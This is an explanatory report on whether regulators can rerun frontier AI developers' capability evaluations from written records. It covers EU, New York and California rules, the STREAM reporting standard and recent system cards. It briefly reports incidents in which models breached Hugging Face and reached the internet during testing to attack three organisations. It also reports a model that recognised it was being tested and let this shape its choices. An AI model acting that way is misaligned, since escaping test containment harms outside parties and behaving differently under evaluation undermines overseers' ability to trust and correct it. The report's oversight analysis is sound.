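# Reproducing a frontier developer's model evaluation from its documentation alone

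## What it takes to run an evaluation again from a written record

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or explaining how to make a biological weapon. Such tests are model evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do. The developer describes its evaluations in a model report, also called a system card or model card. In some jurisdictions, a regulator can obtain a fuller account than the public gets.

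A regulator that wants to check a result could try to run the test again. The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists such reruns among the ways outsiders can confirm a developer's claims. The Forum expects assessors to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. It also admits that a rerun may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, both of which outsiders often have trouble getting.

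### The parts of an evaluation

The simplest evaluation consists of a question, an answer and a rule for marking the answer. Tests of frontier models have more parts, and each can affect the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers most of these parts in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide leaves problems specific to AI agents to other documents. The definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* are a useful supplement on agents.

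A tester first has to identify the exact version of the model that was evaluated. The product name is not enough, because developers keep training a model, attaching tools to it and adding safeguards under the same name. A team tests a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model's weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training). To test for dangerous abilities, the team may use a helpful-only version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals and is not released to the public.

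The test items are the individual problems. An item may be a multiple-choice question or, in a cybersecurity test, a small computer system with a planted weakness that the model must find and exploit. Reproducing such a system requires copying all of it, including its files and software versions. The prompt is the text that presents the item to the model, together with any standing instructions about the model's role or the form of its answer.

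A model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results and gives the model another turn. A model inside a scaffold is an agent, and as Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

Sampling settings include temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, and reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still differ between runs at a temperature of zero, for instance because the company serving the model processes requests in batches. The token budget limits how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may produce or process during an attempt. An agent that runs out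 of budget halfway through a break-in fails the task, even if it might have succeeded with a larger budget.

Each attempt produces a transcript, the full log of the model's inputs, outputs and actions. A grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a program that checks for a secret string of text, a human expert, or another AI model with a marking scheme. A program gives the same verdict every time but may reject a good answer in an unexpected form. An AI grader handles free text better but may give different verdicts on the same answer.

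Finally, testers have to turn the verdicts into one score. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers often run several attempts per task, and the rule for combining them can greatly affect the score. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is p^k. Anthropic gives the example of a 75% success rate and three attempts, where all three succeed about 42% of the time. By the first formula, at least one succeeds about 98% of the time. A developer could therefore truthfully report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same model on the same task.

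Testers choose all these settings through elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. They try different prompts, tools and budgets, and keep what works. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to log every change and to tune on different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final run. It counts tuning and scoring on the same items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

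### Four ways of repeating a test

People use "reproducing a result" for at least four different activities. The least demanding is recomputing a score from saved outputs, which means applying the grader to the transcripts and adding up the verdicts without running the model again. The score should come out exactly the same if the grader is a program, but it may not if the grader is a model. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil language model, reports that one grading model marked the same file of saved replies four times at temperature zero and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 usable replies. Even across the last three passes, 18 of the 100 items did not get the same verdict each time.

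A team can also repeat its own test with the same people, model snapshot and code but fresh outputs. Metrologists, who study measurement, call the closeness of results obtained this way repeatability. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveys the competing definitions and finds much the same meaning in the research literature. Repeating a test shows a developer how much its results vary by chance, but it will not expose a mistake in the code, since the mistake recurs on every run.

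In the other two activities, a different team runs the test. It can use the developer's own code, items, prompts, scaffold and grader, or it can rebuild the test from a description, writing its own code and finding or making whatever else the description mentions but does not contain.

Researchers disagree about what "reproduce" and "replicate" mean. Barba (2018) looked at usage across many fields and found groups using the terms "in utter contradiction with each other". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, has swapped its own definitions. Since *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM has called a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the author's own artifacts, and "replicated" when that team uses artifacts it developed independently.

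*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. The Academies' distinction therefore depends on whether the data are new, while ACM's depends on who made the materials. A repeated model evaluation may meet one definition of reproducibility and not the other. If an outside team runs the model again with the developer's code and the scores agree, it has reproduced the result in ACM's sense. Whether it has done so in the Academies' sense depends on whether "data" refers to the test items, which are old, or to the model's outputs, which are new.

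In this section, a rerun means any attempt by another team to carry out the same evaluation again on the same model. A regulator who has only the developer's documents must rebuild the test from a description, which is the hardest kind of rerun and the one discussed here.

*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) sorts reproduction studies by what the original team shared: text alone, text and code, text and data, or all three. Reproducing an evaluation from its documentation alone is the first kind. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), text alone gives weak reproducibility but strong generalizability. If an independent rebuild produces the same score, the result probably did not depend on some quirk of the developer's code. The regulator learns very little from a different score, because the developer may have made an error, the second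 team may have made one, or the two may have run different tests.

### Reproducibility in the European Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, already gives European regulators a definition of reproducibility. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on dangerous capabilities, applies only to developers of the most advanced models; its drafters had about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Signatories commit to rigorous evaluations, which must be reproducible, internally valid (the result is accurate within the test setting) and externally valid (the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it).

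The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results "using the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions", which is almost identical to the National Academies' wording. This definition assumes that a second team already has the materials, but a written description supplies none of them. A developer can mention 100 test items without including one, or name a scaffold without giving its code. Conditions are slightly easier to describe, since a sentence can state a temperature or a token budget, but the reader still has to recreate them on another system.

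The Code's drafters seem to have seen this difficulty. One of their examples of how a developer may show reproducibility is to securely release the evaluation data, code, environments and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. But their examples also include a successful peer review and a reproduction by an independent third party, and a developer that relies on either could keep the materials to itself. The Code separately calls for a detailed description of the evaluations and their results. A regulator who holds only those documents may therefore be unable to reproduce an evaluation that counts as reproducible under the Code.

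Experience in other areas of science suggests that a written description is a poor substitute for the original materials. The National Academies concluded that a paper's methods section cannot convey enough for others to reproduce the results of complex computations on large volumes of data. More than half of systematic attempts in various fields had failed, mainly because of too little detail about data, code and workflow. The Academies called this evidence incomplete, and it predates today's frontier models, but nothing about those models makes a written description more adequate.

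### An invented record and the questions it raises

An evaluation record is everything a developer has written down about how it ran an evaluation and what it found. The entry below is a made-up record that will serve as a running example.

> The model solved 62 of 100 cyber tasks. It ran as an agent with shell access, and we did our best to elicit its capabilities. Our threshold for concern is 50%.

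The entry reports a score of 62%, which is clearly above the threshold. Gundersen separates an experiment's outcome, the analysis of that outcome and the interpretation of the analysis. Here the outcome consists of the individual attempts, the analysis produces the 62% score, and the interpretation is that the model exceeds the threshold. A regulator may care only about the interpretation. How far two scores can differ and still count as agreeing is a separate statistical question.

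The phrase "agent with shell access" in a written record can describe very different scaffolds. *SA-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents that turn research papers into working code, compared several scaffolds, including two that fit the phrase. One is a bare loop with a shell, a file reader and a search tool. The other, OpenHands, is a widely used software-engineering scaffold with a file editor and a built-in cycle of acting, executing and observing. A second team could choose either and still follow the record faithfully.

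A score of "62 of 100" is ambiguous unless the record includes the number of attempts per task. If the model had one attempt at each task, its success rate was 62%. If it had five, and a task counted as solved when any of them succeeded, the success rate per attempt depends on how difficulty varied across tasks. It would be about 18% if all the tasks were equally hard (0.62 = 1 − (1 − p)^5), but still 62% if some tasks were certain successes and the rest impossible. Real tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. A second team that allowed one attempt per task might therefore score well under the 50% threshold without anyone having made an error.

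Before it could begin, the second team would have to put at least these questions to the developer:

- Which snapshot did you test? Was it the version on sale, an earlier one or a helpful-only version?
- Which 100 tasks did you use, and can we have them, with their files and target systems? Could the model have seen any of them in training?
- What exact text did the model receive, including its standing instructions?
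- Which scaffold did you use, and what tools did it offer besides the shell? Could the agent reach the internet?
- What were the temperature and reasoning effort, and whose servers ran the model?
- How many tokens, turns or hours could the model spend on each task?
- Who or what graded the attempts? How did you count refusals, crashed runs and answers that the model had looked up?
- How many attempts did each task get, and how did you combine them?
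- What did "best elicitation efforts" consist of? How many people worked on it and for how long, what did they try and drop, and did they tune on the same 100 tasks?
- Does the 50% threshold assume this particular scaffold, budget and number of attempts?
- Can we read the transcripts?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to routinely keep much of this: the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates, the sampling and scoring settings, and full logs of the model and any model that graded it. The invented entry contains none of it. These habits are still new. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning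 to emerge".

A team that gets no answers about missing settings has to guess them, because the test will not run until every setting has a value. If ten of the missing details had two reasonable values each, the same written record would fit 1,024 different tests, only one of which the developer ran.

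## What developers must document and what regulators may demand

An academic team that finds a setting missing from an evaluation record has to guess it or ask the developer, which may not answer. A regulator may be able to order the developer to reply, and in the EU it can. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). New York and California have also passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly require developers to publish summaries.

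### What developers write down under EU rules

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. For these models, the minimum documentation set by *Annex XI* includes a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies, along with the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. A developer can supply all of this in prose, and the annex does not list test items or prompts. It also requires a description of the system's architecture "where applicable", which might cover a scaffold.

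Developers that sign the Code of Practice promise more in the Model Report they send to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. They must also describe how they conducted the evaluations, which tests and tasks they used, how they scored them and how they elicited the model's abilities. Where applicable, they must compare the scores with human baselines, across model versions and across evaluation settings.

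To satisfy this measure, the developer in the invented example would have to describe the 100 tasks, the grading and the elicitation work. Writing "we did our best to elicit its capabilities" would not be enough. It is uncertain how detailed the description would have to be. One of the Code's opening principles ties the level of detail in documentation to the size of the risk. That gives the AI Office a reason to expect more detail about a worrying cyber score, but the principle does not specify whether a developer should record the sampling temperature.

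The closest thing to raw data in the Model Report is a set of at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which the developer must include for each relevant evaluation. For an agent, these samples may be whole transcripts. The developer must also include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more random samples, the developer must supply a sufficiently large number.

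These samples can fill some gaps in a description. A full agent transcript contains the exact prompt, the model's tool commands and the number of turns it took. A second team could therefore copy the prompt template, work out much of the tool set and regrade the five attempts.

However, a sample of five transcripts can easily miss grading mistakes. Suppose the model in the invented example made one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, and the grader got ten of the verdicts wrong. A random sample of five transcripts would include at least one of those ten only about 42% of the time. For a 95% chance of including one, the AI Office would need 25 transcripts, and its staff would still have to notice the error. Even a full set of transcripts would not give them the target computers that the agent tried to break into.

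The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version by that date and the full report up to 15 business days later. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A developer generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. Each update includes a version number and a log of changes, which should help the AI Office tell which results belong to which version of a product.

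Other records stay with the developer until the AI Office asks for them. Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. The developer must keep this documentation up to date and retain it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also track the key decisions in its risk assessment, but need not compile them until asked.

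Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep documentation for ten years, much longer than most AI models stay in use, but it sets no period for keeping the snapshot, the scaffold code or the test environment. The Code's separate reproducibility requirement gives developers some reason to preserve these, at least for a while. Even so, the AI Office could receive thorough documentation eight years after a release for a test that nobody can run any more.

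### Asking the developer for more

When the documents leave questions unanswered, the Commission may use Article 91 of the AI Act to request the documentation that the developer already had to draw up, or any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. The formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, specify the information required, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

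A developer that ignores a first request does not immediately face a fine. Euractiv explained in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission can issue a further request, and that the company risks a penalty if it does not answer that one.

Article 91 seems well suited to requesting simple facts missing from the invented record, such as the temperature, the token budget and the number of attempts per task. A developer that knows these details can provide them in an afternoon.

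It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 91 to obtain the 100 tasks and the scaffold code. Article 91 mentions only documentation and information, whereas Article 92, on the Commission's own evaluations, mentions source code by name, so the legislators may have meant to reserve code for Article 92. However, the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), refer to "source code or any other information" in a passage on what developers submit when they respond to preliminary findings, which suggests that code is a kind of information.

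The Commission would also have to show that it needs the code to assess compliance. Its best argument is probably that a developer cannot rely on the Code's promise of reproducible evaluations and then refuse to let the Commission check it. The developer could answer that the Code also allows other proof, such as an independent reproduction.

### Testing the model directly

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. To check whether a developer complies with the Act, it can do this only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. That condition does not apply when the AI Office investigates systemic risks at EU level, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*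 describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence that begins with requests for information. This is accurate for compliance checks, but an investigation of systemic risk can begin with an evaluation of the model.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software send the model text and receive its replies) or through further technical means, including source code. Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about internal testing. For a rerun, this dialogue could be as useful as the access, since the engineers who ran the original test may remember settings they never wrote down.

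Article 2 of the Commission's implementing regulation, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what access can involve. Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, with a time limit. It may also set minimum technical requirements, including latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work the model can process in a given time). Both can affect a score. If a slow connection makes a long agent run exceed its time limit, the grader will count a failure unrelated to the model's ability.

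The Commission can request access well beyond what a paying customer gets. The forms listed in the regulation include internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The Commission may ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees, as long as the request is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

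Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. In a cyber evaluation, a safeguard that made the model refuse every hacking task would seem to be such a constraint. The Commission could therefore argue for a helpful-only version of the model, although Article 2 does not mention one.

Finally, the Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could read the test items in the logs and train its next model on them. When logging is off, the Commission's testers have to save their own transcripts, because the developer will not have a copy.

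Article 2 governs access to a model and does not itself require a developer to make a past test repeatable. The developer in the invented example could hand over the weights, source code and employee accounts after throwing away the scaffold and the 100 tasks behind its 62%, and might still comply fully. The regulation does require access to all "elements of the general-purpose AI model" that the Commission needs, but a set of test tasks is not obviously an element of a model. The Commission would have a better claim to evaluation code that still exists and that employees can open from their ordinary accounts, because it can ask for the same access as employees.

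If the Commission has access to the model but not the developer's test, it could still run its own evaluation. That may show whether the model is dangerous, which is the Commission's main concern, but the result would be weak evidence of whether the developer's report is accurate. If the Commission's tasks are harder, a model that solves 45% of them may well have solved 62% of the developer's.

### How the EU has used its powers so far

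The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the regulator, thought the requests were less simple than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which sets their additional duties.

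Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not write to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

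Virkkunen's account does not mention test items or evaluation code. The question about external evaluators comes closest to addressing reproduction, since evaluators with good access could check a developer's result.

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents they had disclosed over the summer. OpenAI had disclosed that its models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission asked for more information in November, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the resulting changes to the companies' risk assessments.

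No formal investigation had opened by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that proceedings could start in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment.

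This dispute could also affect reruns. Developers run many of their dangerous-capability tests before release, sometimes on versions they never sell. A developer might argue that the exemption covers such a version and refuse access to the snapshot it tested. That would be harder for a signatory of the Code to argue, because the Code's definition of a model includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

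In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about evaluation results. To do that, the EU would need people who can rebuild and run the tests, as well as legal access.

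### New York and California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have required large developers, before deploying a frontier model, to record information on the specific tests they used and the results, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They would have had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the original text.

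Even this clause had weaknesses. Developers only had to record the information "as and when reasonably possible". The clause covered the procedure but not the result, so a record could satisfy it even if a second team followed every step and got a different score. The attorney general could demand to see a developer's safety and security protocol, but the act gave third parties no right to see the records meant to let them replicate the tests. Still, the clause set a useful standard, because it judged a record by whether another team could use it to replicate the test.

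The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the article that contained the clause and replaced it with one that has no equivalent clause. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026.

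Under the new text, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The act does not specify how detailed these summaries must be, so the invented three-sentence record could arguably count as one.

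The amended act's only duty to retain information requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves what the developer cut from the document, but not a prompt or token budget that the document never included.

New York's new office could restore some of what was lost when the legislature removed the replication clause. It can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and a rule on test records would seem to fit that purpose. But the act's examples concern other things, such as information after an incident and the transmission of developers' safety frameworks, and a developer could argue that the legislature removed the clause deliberately.

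The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, is similar to New York's amended law. The law firm ZwillGen explains that all frontier developers must publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state rolling summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. None of these duties requires a developer to hand over a test that someone else could run.

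At the federal level, NIST proposed a standard closer to New York's abandoned clause. Its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1, called for enough detail to reproduce an evaluation. Commenters at Stanford University objected that NIST had not defined how much detail was enough. The amount needed depends on the reader. A team that already has the developer's scaffold may need only a version number and a few settings, while a team starting from nothing needs the code. New York's clause had the same gap because it did not specify how skilled or well equipped the "third parties" would be. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, so a developer could ignore even a precise definition.

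### Descriptions and materials that can be run

Most of these rules require developers to describe their tests. The main exception is the EU's power to demand access, which covers the model more clearly than the test.

| Rule | What it yields | Can another team run it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Detailed description of evaluation strategies and results | No |
| Code of Practice, Measure 7.3 | Results, descriptions and at least five random samples per evaluation | No, though it can regrade the samples |
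| Code of Practice, Measure 10.1 | Detailed descriptions, kept for at least ten years | No |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Existing documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance | Only if "information" includes code and test items |
| AI Act, Article 92, with Article 2 of the implementing regulation | Access to the model, possibly including weights and source code | The model, yes; the developer's past test, not necessarily |
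| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Test records detailed enough to replicate the procedure | Not directly, but it could rebuild the procedure |
| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | No |

The AI Office would have to combine several of these powers to rerun the invented evaluation. It could request the missing settings under Article 91 and access to the model under Article 92. To get the 100 tasks and the scaffold, it would need the developer's cooperation or a broad reading of either article.

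New York's regulator would be in a weaker position because the amended RAISE Act gives it no express power to test a model or demand evaluation code. It would have to work from the developer's summaries and whatever else the developer chose to share.

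## What published evaluation records leave out

A regulator in New York's position would rely mainly on the model reports that developers publish. Several research teams have measured how much these reports and similar documents omit. Their results suggest that a team trying to reproduce an evaluation would have to guess many of the settings, even with one of the more detailed reports.

### The STREAM standard

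In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a model report should contain about each dangerous-capability test. They revised it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) on chemical and biological weapons, though its makers think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws.

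The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- threat relevance (3 criteria), including which scores would indicate a dangerous ability
- test construction, grading and scoring (9), including the number of items and who or what graded the answers
- model elicitation (3)
- model performance (3), including the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty
- baseline performance (5), usually the scores of human experts on the same test
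- interpretation of the results (5), including what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests with and without a human baseline, so no single test has to meet all 28. For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it meets the "minimum" requirements and a whole point if it also meets the "full credit" requirements. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer that uses a published benchmark has to repeat the important details from the original paper.

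The three elicitation criteria matter most for a rerun, because they cover the model and how the testers set it up.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit also requires | What a second team would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards | An estimate of the difference in ability, if the developer did not test the released version | The snapshot |
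| Active safeguards | Which safeguards were on during each test, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they did not, and how far refusals affected the result | Any methods of bypassing safeguards that the developer withheld as dangerous |
| Elicitation | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and what tools and scaffold it had | Prompt design, any fine-tuning data, time or token limits, and settings such as temperature | The scaffold's code, if it is private, and possibly the exact prompts |

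A developer can earn half a point for elicitation without stating the token budget or the temperature, which are required only for full credit. The invented record from earlier would earn nothing, because it mentions a tool but does not describe the prompts, the sampling or the scaffold.

A developer could earn a perfect STREAM score without publishing the whole test. Full credit for test items requires only one example with an answer, and the developer may redact parts of it. A team rerunning the invented evaluation would then have only one of the 100 cyber tasks. McCaslin and colleagues write that many of the details they ask for are needed to reproduce a result, but caution that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication of every result, because the model version, scaffold or test may be private.

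A good report would still reduce the guesswork. If it settled seven of the ten missing details in the earlier example, the 1,024 possible tests would shrink to eight. STREAM also asks for results under other conditions, such as better tools or a larger budget, which would help a regulator judge how much a wrong guess could matter.

### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, so the comparison probably makes the industry as a whole look better than it is.

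For most of the tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, but only one did this for the Gemini report. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. A report had to include every element of the minimum to earn even partial credit, so a developer that described its prompts, tools and scaffold but not its sampling would get nothing for elicitation.

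The researchers counted 23 criteria, apparently because they treated alternatives as one criterion. They recorded the best result that any of the three reports achieved on each:

| Best result in any of the three reports | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 8 |
| Partially satisfied | 8 |
| Not satisfied | 7 |

Individual tests scored lower than this combined result. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test reached 11 of 23, and Google's reached 5 of 19.

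Elicitation was one of seven criteria for which none of the three companies met even the minimum on any test. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many model reports contain some basic information about it. A reader might learn, for example, that a model had a search tool but not how the testers sampled its answers.

None of the reports included an example test question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a complicated procedure. A second team could write 33 questions on the same subject but could not check whether they were equally hard.

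The companies also left out different things. All three used versions of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each could have improved its report by including the kind of figures a competitor gave, without revealing anything the industry treats as secret.

Three reports on one kind of danger are a small sample, and the researchers accept that others might score some criteria differently. They had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

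### System cards from 2026

A more recent card shows how far that improvement had gone on elicitation by September 2026. The verdicts below are this report's own informal assessment of the biology tests in that card against STREAM's three elicitation criteria, made without STREAM's makers. One card cannot represent every developer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users. The biology tests include three automated ones that Anthropic uses to judge whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

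The card contradicts itself about which model version was tested. Anthropic first states that it ran all the evaluations in the section on catastrophic risks on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it states that it used several snapshots for the chemical and biological tests, and that several of the scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, but it does not identify those scores. STREAM's minimum requires a clear version label for each evaluation, so the three automated tests appear not to meet it. A regulator repeating one of them would not know which snapshot to request.

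Anthropic does better on safeguards. It says that it used the helpful-only version because refusals were lowering scores, and that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. That probably meets the minimum for the tests that used this version, but Anthropic does not give the number of refusals, which STREAM suggests including.

On elicitation, Anthropic states that the people who tested the model by hand generally had extended thinking, web search and research tools. It gives much less information about the automated tests. Two of these tests require the model to work as an agent and plan how to acquire a virus from beginning to end. The passage on them does not specify the scaffold, tools, prompts, sampling settings or token budget. Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for details, but STREAM does not count information in other documents,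 so this passage would fall short of the minimum.

Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. Without the missing settings, a second team with a slightly worse scaffold could easily score below 0.80 on the first task and conclude that the result is not notable.

Anthropic does not seem to consider such settings secret. In the same card, it states that the model had a GPU, two hours of tool use and one million tokens for another test, which involved designing RNA sequences. It also reports confidence intervals and an expert baseline for its updated virology test, and explains why it no longer trusts a test of whether the model can evade DNA screening. The card is more useful for interpreting the scores than for reproducing them.

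Other cards from 2026 are similarly uneven. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and that a test of covert influence campaigns used a helpful-only version. This is the sort of labelling that STREAM calls for.

Version names can still be ambiguous. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and they are again one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. In another report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". A second team that asked only for Mythos 5.2 might receive different weights from those METR tested.

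In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested and let this affect a choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a second team cannot predict how the model will behave if the team's test looks more or less artificial than the original.

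Developers also correct their cards after publication. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, from "max" to "high". A team that followed the original card would have used the wrong setting. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training the model. Both companies listed the changes in a log, but a regulator still has to check which edition of a card it is using.

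### Evaluation reporting in general

Tests of dangerous capabilities make up a small part of published AI evaluation. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at other kinds of tests as well. They built a system that combines public information about tests, test runs and models, and applied it to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

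The system judges reproducibility mainly by checking for the temperature, top-p (a related randomness setting), the maximum output length, the prompt template and the reasoning settings. At least one required field was empty for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where results from a developer and a third party could be paired, the developers had filled in 0.0% of the fields and the third parties 16.6%.

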